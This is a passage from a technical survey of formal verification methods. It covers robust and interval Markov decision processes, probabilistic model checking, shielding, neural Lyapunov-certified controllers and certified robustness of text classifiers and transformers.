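Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and then says what colour it is. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, but rectangularity allows the mixture of blue and green to differ between the two announcements. If the 60 balls are all green for the first announcement and all blue for the second, the calculated chance of red is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Swapping the two mixtures gives a chance of 1.

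Iyengar suggests that the assumption suits road traffic better than data networks, because traffic conditions have time to change before a driver returns to the same junction, whereas a message may return to the same node almost at once. He also proved that, for policies that depend only on the current state, it makes no difference whether the probabilities can change between visits.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, as Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013. The 3-SAT problem, which Katz and colleagues used for neural networks, shows why. Give each variable c an unknown probability x between 0 and 1. For each clause, build a route with three checkpoints, one per term. The checkpoint for "c" causes a crash with probability x, and the checkpoint for "not c" causes one with probability 1 − x. The system takes a route at random. The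 worst-case chance of reaching the goal is zero only if some choice of the unknown probabilities gives every route a checkpoint that is certain to cause a crash, and that choice solves the 3-SAT problem. With rectangularity, each checkpoint's probability could vary separately, so the calculated worst case would always be zero, even when the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions depend on the same unknown x, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The first earns 100 − 50x on average and the second 50 + 50x. Always taking the same action guarantees only 55, but tossing a coin between them earns an average of 75 for every x, provided nature chooses x without seeing the result.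 Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), point out that such policies may be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that these two kinds of rectangular set are the only ones that stay tractable whatever the rewards are. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) developed a single solution method for a broad class of problems with s-rectangular sets.

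### Model checking with probabilities

Researchers in formal methods had their own version of this model, the interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability lies in an interval and there are no actions to choose. Suilen and colleagues report that many of the main algorithms came from AI and operations research, while formal methods produced the more mature tools. The best known are the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm, which can both check interval MDPs. PRISM offers somewhat more help with building these models, while Storm is stronger on parametric MDPs, where the probabilities are formulas that can share unknowns.

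Users of these tools write specifications in a temporal logic such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). The drone's specification is

P≥0.65 [¬crash U goal]

It requires that, with probability at least 0.65, the drone avoids a crash until (U) it reaches the goal. PCTL formulas can also include deadlines and nest one probability requirement inside another.

Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, found a fast way to check such specifications when the sets are convex and rectangular. For the drone, the task is to find the largest V that satisfies

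V ≤ P(goal) + P(retry) × V, for every distribution P in the set

This is a linear programme with infinitely many constraints. Puggelli and colleagues replaced the worst case over P with its dual problem, much as Wong and Kolter did for neural networks. The result is a finite convex problem that a standard solver can handle. Earlier methods listed every corner of the set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. The new method takes polynomial time, except that a deadline of k steps multiplies the running time by k.

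They applied it to a protocol in which four computers reach a common decision by repeatedly flipping coins. A setting R controls how long they flip before deciding. With fair coins, a larger R raises the guaranteed probability that all four settle on a particular value, up to a limit of 0.5. If one computer's coin may be biased by as little as 1%, the guaranteed probability soon falls as R grows, and with a bias of up to 15% it quickly drops to zero. An engineer who trusted the exact model would therefore choose a large R, which makes the protocol more vulnerable to a faulty or malicious computer. In a second test, on a protocol that assigns network addresses, uncertainty raised the worst-case probability of missing a deadline by a factor of up to about 15.

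### Checking every policy or choosing one

Puggelli and colleagues' method checks that a property holds for every policy, so it can find the worst case with a single minimisation over both the policies and the uncertain probabilities. Planning is harder because it must choose actions that maximise the value under the probabilities that minimise it. Suilen and colleagues note that the obvious linear programme for this problem is no longer convex.

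*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies robust Markov decision processes with (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities. Computing a fixed policy's worst case takes polynomial time, while deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is in NP. A polynomial-time method for that decision would also solve parity games, a kind of two-player game on graphs for which no such method was known when the paper appeared.

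The difficulty depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is fixed in advance, robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, takes polynomial time. For uncertainty sets that limit the change in each probability separately, *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends this to general intervals. It also writes out a finite series of policy-iteration steps as constraints, producing a single linear programme that gives the optimal robust policies.

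### Learning the sets from data

The intervals can come from observation. If an event occurs in a share q of n independent tries, Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true probability is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of q. Suppose 220 test landings include 154 successes, 44 crashes and 22 retries. For 95% confidence in both intervals together, each gets δ = 0.025, and the formula gives 0.1. The intervals are then 0.6 to 0.8 for success and 0.1 to 0.3 for a crash, as in the example. Four times as many landings with the same shares would halve the margin to 0.05. The worst case would rise to 0.65/0.9, or about 0.722, which is enough to prove "at least 0.7".

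The proof covers every distribution in the intervals, but there is up to a 5% chance that the intervals miss the true probabilities. Larger models must divide that 5% among more intervals, so each combination of state and action needs more tries. With 1,000 combinations and two intervals for each, a margin of 0.1 takes 565 tries per combination instead of 220. The guarantee also assumes that conditions in use match those during the tests.

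Iyengar tested a related method on random problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the planner decides when to stop a process and collect a reward. He estimated the probabilities from a long simulated run and built sets around them at confidence levels of up to 95%. At 95%, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimates were exactly right, but its worst-case value over that set was more than 2.5 times as high. Because the robust policy had been optimised for that worst case, its value there was bound to be higher, so only the size of the gain is informative. Iyengar suggests the loss was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

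### From continuous systems to interval models

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. Engineers can divide the range of states into cells and treat each cell as one state of an interval MDP. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on the exact starting point, so the interval has to cover the probabilities for every starting point in the cell.

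Suppose a robot on a line tries to move 1 metre to the right, with a random error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1, and the goal is the cell from 1 to 2. It always reaches the goal cell from 0.5, but only half the time from either end of its starting cell. The interval for its probability of reaching the goal is therefore 0.5 to 1. Cutting the starting cell into quarters narrows this to 0.75 to 1 for the two middle quarters and 0.5 to 0.75 for the outer two.

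A policy for the interval model can then control the real system by looking up the system's current cell and taking the action listed there. The policy's worst-case probability in the model is a lower bound on its probability in the real system. *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete Time Stochastic Systems* combines this construction with PCTL model checking and a procedure for refining the cells. Badings and co-authors have built such abstractions for systems with non-Gaussian noise.

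Neural networks can be part of these models. In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (2025), a lecture by Kwiatkowska, a network estimates which grid cell a parking vehicle is in, and an ordinary program chooses the next move. A verifier works backwards through the network to find all the positions that produce the same estimate, and the planner uses these regions to divide the space.

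### Shielding

A shield restricts a learning agent to actions that a model shows to be safe enough. For each action, it computes the worst-case probability of staying safe and blocks the action if that probability is below a threshold. In the landing example, a shield with a threshold of 0.65 allows the first site (0.667) and blocks the second (0.6), whatever rewards the agent has learned to expect. The agent can choose freely among the allowed actions, so nobody has to verify the learning algorithm, but the guarantee depends on the model being right.

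Checking each action separately isn't always enough. Suppose an action leads safely to a second state with probability 0.8, where the agent can choose between actions that are safe with probability 0.9 and 0.7. The first action passes a threshold of 0.65, because following it with the safer second action gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The riskier second action also passes, at 0.7. But an agent that takes the first action and then the riskier one stays safe with probability only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. To guarantee 0.65 overall, the shield has to keep track of the risk already taken.

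Kwiatkowska describes a shield for a robot moving through a crowd. A learned model predicts where the pedestrians will walk, and a statistical method called adaptive conformal prediction puts error margins around the predictions. The planner builds the shield as the robot moves, for whatever safety threshold the user sets. This approach outperformed earlier methods on recorded pedestrian data.

### Over-caution and state explosion

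Robust plans can be too cautious because the uncertainty set includes combinations of values that never occur. One remedy is to choose a set whose shape excludes such combinations. Puggelli and colleagues cite a portfolio problem in which interval uncertainty leads to putting all the money into one asset. An ellipsoidal set, which excludes the case where everything goes wrong at once, leads to spreading the money across assets. Their method accepts both shapes.

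Another remedy is to model the shared cause, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* does by making all the transition probabilities depend on a common set of uncertain factors. Parametric MDPs are more general because they allow any formula with shared unknowns, but the resulting problems are generally not convex. *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) solves a series of convex approximations instead.

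If some conditions are more likely than others, one can sample conditions instead of planning for the worst case. Badings's doctoral thesis (2025) develops sampling methods that need no assumptions about how the unknowns are distributed. For a drone in changeable weather, one could draw 100 past days at random and check a fixed policy against each day's model. If the policy meets its specification on all 100, we can be 95% confident that it does so on at least 97% of days, because a policy that met it less often would pass all 100 checks less than 5% of the time. Unlike a robust guarantee, this one allows the policy to fail on some days.

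The number of states is the other main obstacle. In tests with a one-hour limit, Puggelli and colleagues' method took 22 minutes on a model with about 1.3 million states and transitions and ran out of time on one with 14 million. PRISM solved the larger model in 31 minutes, but only with exact probabilities. In *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014) reduce such models by merging states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of uncertain branches at a state, a number they found can be small in practice. Statistical model checking avoids building the whole model by simulating runs and putting confidence intervals around the results, but its results are less precise.

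Neither approach solves the problem that, in continuous systems, the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of a drone's three position and three speed variables into 100 ranges gives 10¹² cells. Training a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function can avoid the need for such a grid.

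## Controllers trained together with a proof, from 2019

A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action many times a second. Each action affects the next state, so small errors can build up over thousands of steps. Control theory provides functions that reduce a claim about a system's whole path to a condition on single steps, which a verifier can check. Since 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as these functions, together with the controllers that the functions certify.

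### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Let x be the current state and x′ the next one, after the controller has acted. The target x* is an equilibrium, a state in which the controlled system stays put. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, a little like its energy, such that

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1

If κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at every step, so at most about 0.5% remains after 50 steps, and the state must approach the target. In continuous time, the third condition requires the rate of change of V to be negative everywhere except at the target.

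These conditions usually hold only in some box B around the target, and a path that starts in the box may leave it while V is still falling. Researchers therefore look for a smaller region, the states in B where V is below some level ρ. Li and colleagues write the specification as follows. For every x in B,

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B

A path that starts in the region then never leaves it, because each next state is in B and has a lower V. Every such path converges to the target, so the region is called a region of attraction.

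A barrier function h proves safety instead. It is positive or zero at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and wherever it is not negative it must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh, for some α > 0

On the boundary h is 0, so under the condition it cannot be falling, and no path crosses into the unsafe states. For example, h could be the distance x between a robot and a wall. If the robot approaches at a speed equal to x, then h changes at the rate −h, so the condition holds with α = 1 and the robot never reaches the wall. If it approaches at a constant speed of 1, then for any α the condition fails once x is below 1/α.

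### An example in one dimension

Suppose the system is x′ = 1.2x + u, so that without control the state moves 20% further from 0 at every step. A network with two ReLUs supplies the action:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This equals −x, so the next state is 0.2x. With V(x) = |x|, V falls by exactly 0.8|x| at every step.

The proof is harder for a verifier that uses interval arithmetic. On a piece from a to a + w, with a positive, 1.2x is at most 1.2(a + w) and u is at most −a. Interval arithmetic bounds these terms separately, even though both depend on the same x, so its upper bound on x′ is 0.2a + 1.2w. V(x) is at least a, so the verifier can prove that V falls only if 0.2a + 1.2w is less than a, which means w must be less than 2a/3.

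Each piece can therefore end just below 5/3 times its starting value. Six pieces cover the range from 0.05 to 1, because (5/3)⁶ is about 21 and the range spans a factor of 20. But no finite number of pieces reaches 0, since a piece that starts at 0 would need a width below 0.

CROWN's backward pass keeps track of the shared x and computes x′ = 0.2x exactly for positive x, so it needs only one piece. Real systems involve sines and products, for which linear bounds also leave a gap, so the difficulty near the target returns.

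One remedy is to leave a small region around the target out of the proof. In the example, the checks on the six pieces and their mirror images prove that every path from [−1, 1] comes within 0.05 of the target. Interval bounds show that the next state from there is at most 0.06 away. Beyond 0.05, the proof that V falls applies again, so the path stays within 0.06. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues use two levels of V, c₁ and c₂. They verify the fall in V only between these levels, and they also verify that no path leaves through the sides of the box. Every path that starts below c₂ then drops below c₁ in finite time and remains there. The proof doesn't establish that the path converges to the exact target.

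Another remedy is for the verifier to accept any change in V below a small tolerance. A tolerance of 0.000001 allows 27 pieces to cover the range from 0 to 1, including 0. This proof is also slightly weaker, because V might rise by less than the tolerance very close to the target.

### The learner–verifier loop

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a paper first presented in 2019, trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together by alternating between two programs:

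1. Draw random states from the region of interest.
2. The learner adjusts the weights of the controller and of V to reduce the average violation over those states. The violation is max(0, −V) plus max(0, rate of change of V), with V(0)² added to the average.
3. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, add it to the training states and return to step 2. If no such state exists, the controller is stable.

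This method is also a form of robust optimisation, with the region of states as the perturbation set. The learner lowers the loss on examples, as in adversarial training, but the loop ends only when the verifier accepts the result.

The verifier was dReal, an SMT solver for formulas with nonlinear functions of real numbers. Its answer is reliable when it finds no violation, but a state it reports as a violation may only come close to violating the condition. Such false alarms do no harm here, because they only give the learner extra training points. Chang and colleagues excluded states whose squared coordinates sum to less than a constant ε. They used smooth tanh networks for V, because the rate of change of V depends on its gradient, which jumps in a ReLU network.

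The loop succeeded on an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a two-link robot and a hovering fan with six state variables. Searching for violations took less than a tenth as long as learning. The regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller based on a linear approximation of the system near the target.

Some of the guarantees are weaker than this suggests. For the fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in dReal. For the robot they used ε = 0.01, which by their formula excludes a ball of radius 0.1 from the check, while the verified domain has a radius of only 0.5. The controllers were also simple, almost always linear functions of the state.

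FOSSIL, first released in 2021, turned the loop into a general tool. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, added controller training and five further properties to the original stability and safety. For one inverted pendulum, the specification required every path that starts within 2 units of the target in each variable to

- stay within 3 units throughout
- come within 0.1 units of the target
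- remain within 0.2 units from then on

The tool found a controller and a proof in 50 seconds. Edwards and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 17 test problems, and it succeeded in at least 90% of runs on all but one. The exception was a safety problem with eight state variables, where it succeeded in 70% of runs. The other problems had at most three variables. The loop is not guaranteed to end, so Edwards and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it had not finished after 25 or 100 rounds, depending on the property. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it surprising that an imprecise learner and a formal verifier work so well together on so many problems.

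### Finding the worst violation exactly

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used ReLU-type networks for the controller, for V and for a learned model of the physical system. Everything is then piecewise linear, and a mixed-integer programme like the one in Tjeng and colleagues' verifier can find the state with the largest violation. Their Lyapunov function is

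V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁

where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix that never maps a non-zero vector to zero, and |·|₁ adds up absolute values. The first two terms cancel at the target, so V is 0 there whatever the weights. Around the target they are usually linear, which would make V negative on one side, and the last term corrects this if R is large enough. *PolarNet* (2026) builds more of the requirements into the network, which by design has a single critical point. At any other point where the gradient of V vanished, V could not fall in continuous time.

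Dai and colleagues compared two ways of using the solver's answers. The first adds the counterexamples to a training set, as Chang and colleagues did. The second, which uses no training set, fixes the on–off choices after each search at their values for the worst state. This leaves a linear problem whose optimum can be written as a formula in the weights, and the method then takes a gradient step to reduce the worst violation. The second method solves the inner maximisation exactly, which PGD cannot guarantee.

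| System | State variables | Growing training set | Worst violation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | no result in 5 days | 65.7 hours |

Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method overfits, because a limited number of counterexamples cannot represent a 12-dimensional space. They call the comparison inconclusive. They ran the largest system only three times, and the 948-second average leaves out two runs that timed out.

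They also simulated the planar quadrotor from 10,000 random starting states. The neural controller brought it to the target from 9,996 of them. An LQR controller did so from only 8,078, mainly because it ignores the limits on thrust. Some of the starting states lay outside the verified region, so the simulations suggest that the neural controller works from more states than the proof covers.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the integer programme with α,β-CROWN and used PGD to find counterexamples for training. It also required V to fall only where V is below ρ, as in the specification above, rather than throughout the box. This made it possible to certify controllers that receive sensor readings instead of the true state (output feedback). A second network, the observer, estimates the state from the readings, and the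 proof has to cover the estimation errors as well as the true state, which doubles the number of variables. For a planar quadrotor with four state variables and four simulated lidar beams, verification took 8.9 hours.

### Training on the verifier's bound

Controllers trained on counterexamples, like adversarially trained classifiers, are often slow to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, addressed this by applying certified training to controllers. They first combined the whole specification into one function:

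g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + the amount by which x′ lies outside B}

The first term is zero or negative when x is outside the region of attraction, where nothing needs proving. The second is zero when V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. The specification therefore holds if g is at most 0 everywhere in B. Linear bound propagation computes an upper bound on g from the weights of the controller and V, and training minimises that bound.

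Certified training for images uses a tiny box around each example. Here B contains every state of interest, and a single bound over all of it would be useless. Shi and colleagues therefore let the training data consist of boxes that together fill B, and divide them as training proceeds:

1. Cut B into a regular grid of between about 12,000 and 58,000 boxes, depending on the system.
2. Compute the bound on g for each box and adjust the weights to lower the positive ones.
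3. After each pass through the data, cut every box whose bound is still positive in half, along the variable that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. A box that has passed may fail again when the weights change, and then it too gets divided.

The one-dimensional example shows why uneven pieces help. A regular grid from 0.05 to 1 would need 29 pieces, because every piece must be narrow enough for the hardest spot, next to 0.05. Repeatedly halving only the pieces that fail produces nine, with the narrowest near the target. Training on the bound can also improve the controller. If the action is −kx, raising k from 1 to 1.2 increases the largest provable width from 2a/3 to 5a/6 and reduces the number of well-chosen pieces needed from six to five.

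The loss has two further terms. The first, which has a very small weight, is the violation at the worst state that PGD finds in each box, and it removes obvious counterexamples early. The second keeps the region of attraction from shrinking, since a controller could satisfy the specification trivially if V were above ρ almost everywhere. It samples random states from B and lowers V when too few of them have V below ρ.

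The guarantee comes from a final run of α,β-CROWN. Shi and colleagues modified the verifier to start from the boxes left over from training, so it does not have to divide B again from the beginning. The next table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues. Region sizes are estimated volumes in the space of state variables, so they are comparable only within a row.

| System | Variables | Verification, Yang and colleagues | Verification, Shi and colleagues | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, Shi and colleagues |
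|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s | 2.2 s | 187 | 458 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 34 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Inverted pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 3.3 | 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The method also worked on two systems for which Yang and colleagues had no model. On the first, a cart balancing a pole, it certified a region about 36 times as large as the one in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 paper had also reported a controller for the second, a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically, but Yang and colleagues found a fault in the paper's implementation, and its training no longer worked once they had fixed the fault.

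The larger regions are the clearest gain. The time savings are less general, because training on bounds is slow. For the planar quadrotor with full state information, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8.1 minutes, so the total rose from 1.24 hours with the earlier method to 1.51. With output feedback, the total fell from about nine hours to 2.8. Much of that saving came from reusing the training boxes, since without them the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Li and colleagues give a speed-up of only five times for the planar quadrotor, much less than these figures imply.

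### Adding disturbances

The tutorial by Li and colleagues extends the same approach to systems with disturbances such as wind. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, the condition becomes

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν

If ν/κ is at most ρ, then V stays below ρ along any path that starts with V below ρ. In the one-dimensional example with an unknown push of up to 0.1, V(x′) is at most 0.2V(x) + 0.1, so κ is 0.8 and ν/κ is 0.125. The state may never settle at 0, but it cannot leave any interval around 0 that extends at least 0.125 each way.

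A barrier function h can also certify that a safe action exists before anyone has chosen a controller. At every safe state, some allowed action must keep h from falling too fast. If the action affects the motion linearly and the allowed actions form a polytope, a best action is at a corner, so the verifier only needs to check the corners.

### Proofs over a few seconds

Many controllers come without a Lyapunov function. For these, reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system can reach. Intervals are usually too imprecise for this. In the one-dimensional example, states between 0.5 and 1 move to between 0.1 and 0.2 after one step and between 0.02 and 0.04 after two. Interval arithmetic instead gives a growing range, from −0.4 to 0.7 after one step and from −1.18 to 1.24 after two.

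ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests tools that use more expressive shapes. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the four that took part in its neural-network category in 2026:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes with products of the shared terms.
- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the controller with Taylor models of the physical system, which are polynomials with an error interval.
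- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system.
- immrax uses intervals or polytopes together with CROWN. It treats the controller as acting continuously, although the benchmarks update the action only at fixed intervals, so it analyses slightly different systems.

The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025. In one of them, a car with a neural cruise controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. In another, a controller must steer a small vehicle to a target area within ten seconds. The organisers ran all the tools on the same hardware but did not rank them, because they aim to survey what current tools can do. They also caution that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools over others.

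The VerticalCAS benchmark tests whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids a collision, a question that Katz and colleagues left open about ACAS Xu. Nine small ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, are used to advise the pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The benchmark models the pilot's choice of acceleration and the aircraft's motion, and defines a near collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

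These proofs cover a limited time and often a small set of starting states. In the car benchmark, the controlled car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 units. A Lyapunov proof covers all future time and a whole region, but someone has to find V. The main verification competition also has a control benchmark, cersyve, whose systems have two to six state variables. Ladner and colleagues list ACT and α,β-CROWN among the tools that entered it in 2026.

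### The number of state variables

As with the grids used in planning, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing only the difficult boxes delays this growth but does not prevent it. For the quadrotor with output feedback, Shi and colleagues' training data grew from 44,032 boxes to more than 20 million. The bounds verified 94% of these boxes directly, and α,β-CROWN had to check another 2.7 billion pieces to finish the proof. The networks were tiny, with eight neurons in each hidden layer of the controller.

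The certified regions also fill less of the box as the number of variables grows. The region fills about 80% of the box for the pendulum with small torque, 1% for the quadrotor with six variables and 0.1% for the one with eight, based on the volumes that Shi and colleagues report. Part of the decline is geometric. Their quadrotor certificates use a quadratic V, whose level sets are ellipsoids, and the largest ellipsoid inside a box fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons as well as on state variables to handle larger systems.

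### The model of the physical system

Every proof in this section concerns equations or a learned model, and the real machine may behave differently. In the one-dimensional example, the controller still works if the true coefficient is 1.5 instead of 1.2, because the state then halves at every step. If the coefficient is 2.1, the state grows by 10% at every step, so the controller fails even though the proof is correct for a coefficient of 1.2.

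Dai and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. Their solver could handle only a small network as a model of a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, and that network's mean squared error was about 100 times that of their other models. In simulations, V always fell with the learned model, as they had proved, but sometimes rose with the original equations. The simulated quadrotor still reached its target every time, although the proof did not apply to those equations.

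In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) learn the dynamics, the controller and the Lyapunov function together and derive conditions under which the unknown system is also stable. Any such guarantee depends on knowing how far the learned model can differ from the real system. One can treat that error as a disturbance, as in Li and colleagues' condition, but must still establish its limit by measurement.

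Shi and colleagues also simplify time by replacing continuous motion with steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, so their proofs don't cover the moments in between. The proofs also require a model of the sensors. In the quadrotor example, a short formula gives the length of each lidar beam from the drone's height and tilt, but no comparable formula gives the image that a camera would record.

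## Language models, from 2019

A proof about an image classifier usually covers every image that can be made by slightly changing the pixels of a given image. Text has no equally natural perturbation set, because words cannot vary by small amounts as pixel values can. Changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "now safe" becomes "not safe", while a paraphrase can keep the meaning using entirely different words.

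Verifiers usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word). Most current models are transformers, which multiply uncertain numbers together, so errors in the verifier's bounds grow quickly. The models' outputs are also long. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, chooses each token from 50,257 possibilities, so a reply of 100 tokens could be any of about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences.

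Verifying a ReLU network is always possible, though slow in the worst case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some input makes an idealised transformer encoder produce a given result. The question becomes decidable with the fixed-width arithmetic of real computers, but it is still hard.

### Every combination of synonyms

A 20-word sentence with ten permitted words in each position, counting the original, has 10²⁰ versions. Checking them all at a million per second would take about three million years. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) avoids checking each version by drawing one box per position around the embeddings of all the permitted words. The twenty boxes cover every combination, and interval bound propagation (IBP) propagates them through the network.

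The boxes also contain points that match no word. Suppose two synonyms have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a positive score v₁ + v₂ − 0.5 means a favourable review. Both words score 0.5, but the box around them includes (0, 0), which scores −0.5, so the proof fails. If an extra layer first replaces v₁ with v₁ + v₂, both words, and every point in the new box, have 1 as their first coordinate. Jia and colleagues trained such a layer together with the classifier. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development examples.

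They tested the method on IMDB film reviews, which have a median of 10³¹ permitted versions each. The attack in this table is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates and combines substitutions:

| Training of a convolutional network | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

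Certified training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and accuracy on unaltered examples fell from 83% to 79%. Certifying 1,000 film reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

These guarantees depend on the list of synonyms. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, chosen using word vectors designed to keep opposites apart. They also considered treating all linked synonyms as one word, which would make robustness automatic, but chains of near-synonyms would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good" and "bad". The proofs do not cover inserted or deleted words.

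Po-Sen Huang and colleagues published a similar method at the same time in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They enclosed the permitted changes in a simplex, a many-dimensional version of a triangle, before applying IBP. Their method covered changes to single characters as well as synonyms. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify that synonym substitutions do not affect toxicity detection or introduce gender bias.

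### Bounding a transformer

For each token, a transformer's attention layer gives every token a score, the dot product of two lists of numbers computed from the embeddings. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average of further numbers computed from the tokens. The dot product and the weighted average both multiply uncertain numbers together, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights.

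Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for these operations. The largest and smallest products of two intervals occur at their endpoints. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. With two tokens whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 1, the true average is always 1, but interval arithmetic allows both weights to be low or high at once, so it returns a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

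Zhouxing Shi and four co-authors replaced the intervals with linear bounds in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). For x of at least l and y between l′ and u′,

l′x + ly − ll′ ≤ xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′

Both bounds are linear, so a verifier can pass them backwards through the network as CROWN does. For example, x² − 3x lies between −2.25 and −2 when x is between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds x² and 3x separately and gives a range of −5 to 1. The linear bounds on x² are 2x − 1 and 3x − 2, and subtracting 3x from each gives a range of −3 to −2. Shi and colleagues applied the method to transformers of up to three layers, with changes to the embeddings of one or two words.

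Gregory Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) and rewrote softmax in terms of differences between scores, so that anything the scores share cancels out. For example, if two scores are t and t + 1, with t between −1 and 1, the second weight is always 0.73. Using the difference, which is always 1, gives this exact weight, while bounding each score separately with an interval only places it between 0.27 and 0.95. Their verifier handled transformers of up to 12 layers, certified radii up to 28 times as large as the earlier method's, and could prove robustness to synonyms in long sentences.

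Depth remains a problem because multiplication compounds errors. If a bound is 10% too high, its square is 21% too high, and after four rounds of squaring it is 359% too high. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT, a widely used transformer. The paper's own method, a form of randomised smoothing that adds noise to the model's internal representation, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

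### Boxes around whole sentences

Another approach verifies only a small classifier that takes its input from a fixed language model. The language model turns each sentence into a single embedding, and the classifier uses the embedding to decide, for example, whether a user is asking for medical advice. The safeNLP benchmark in the annual verification competition has this form, and Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN and ACT among the tools that entered it in 2026.

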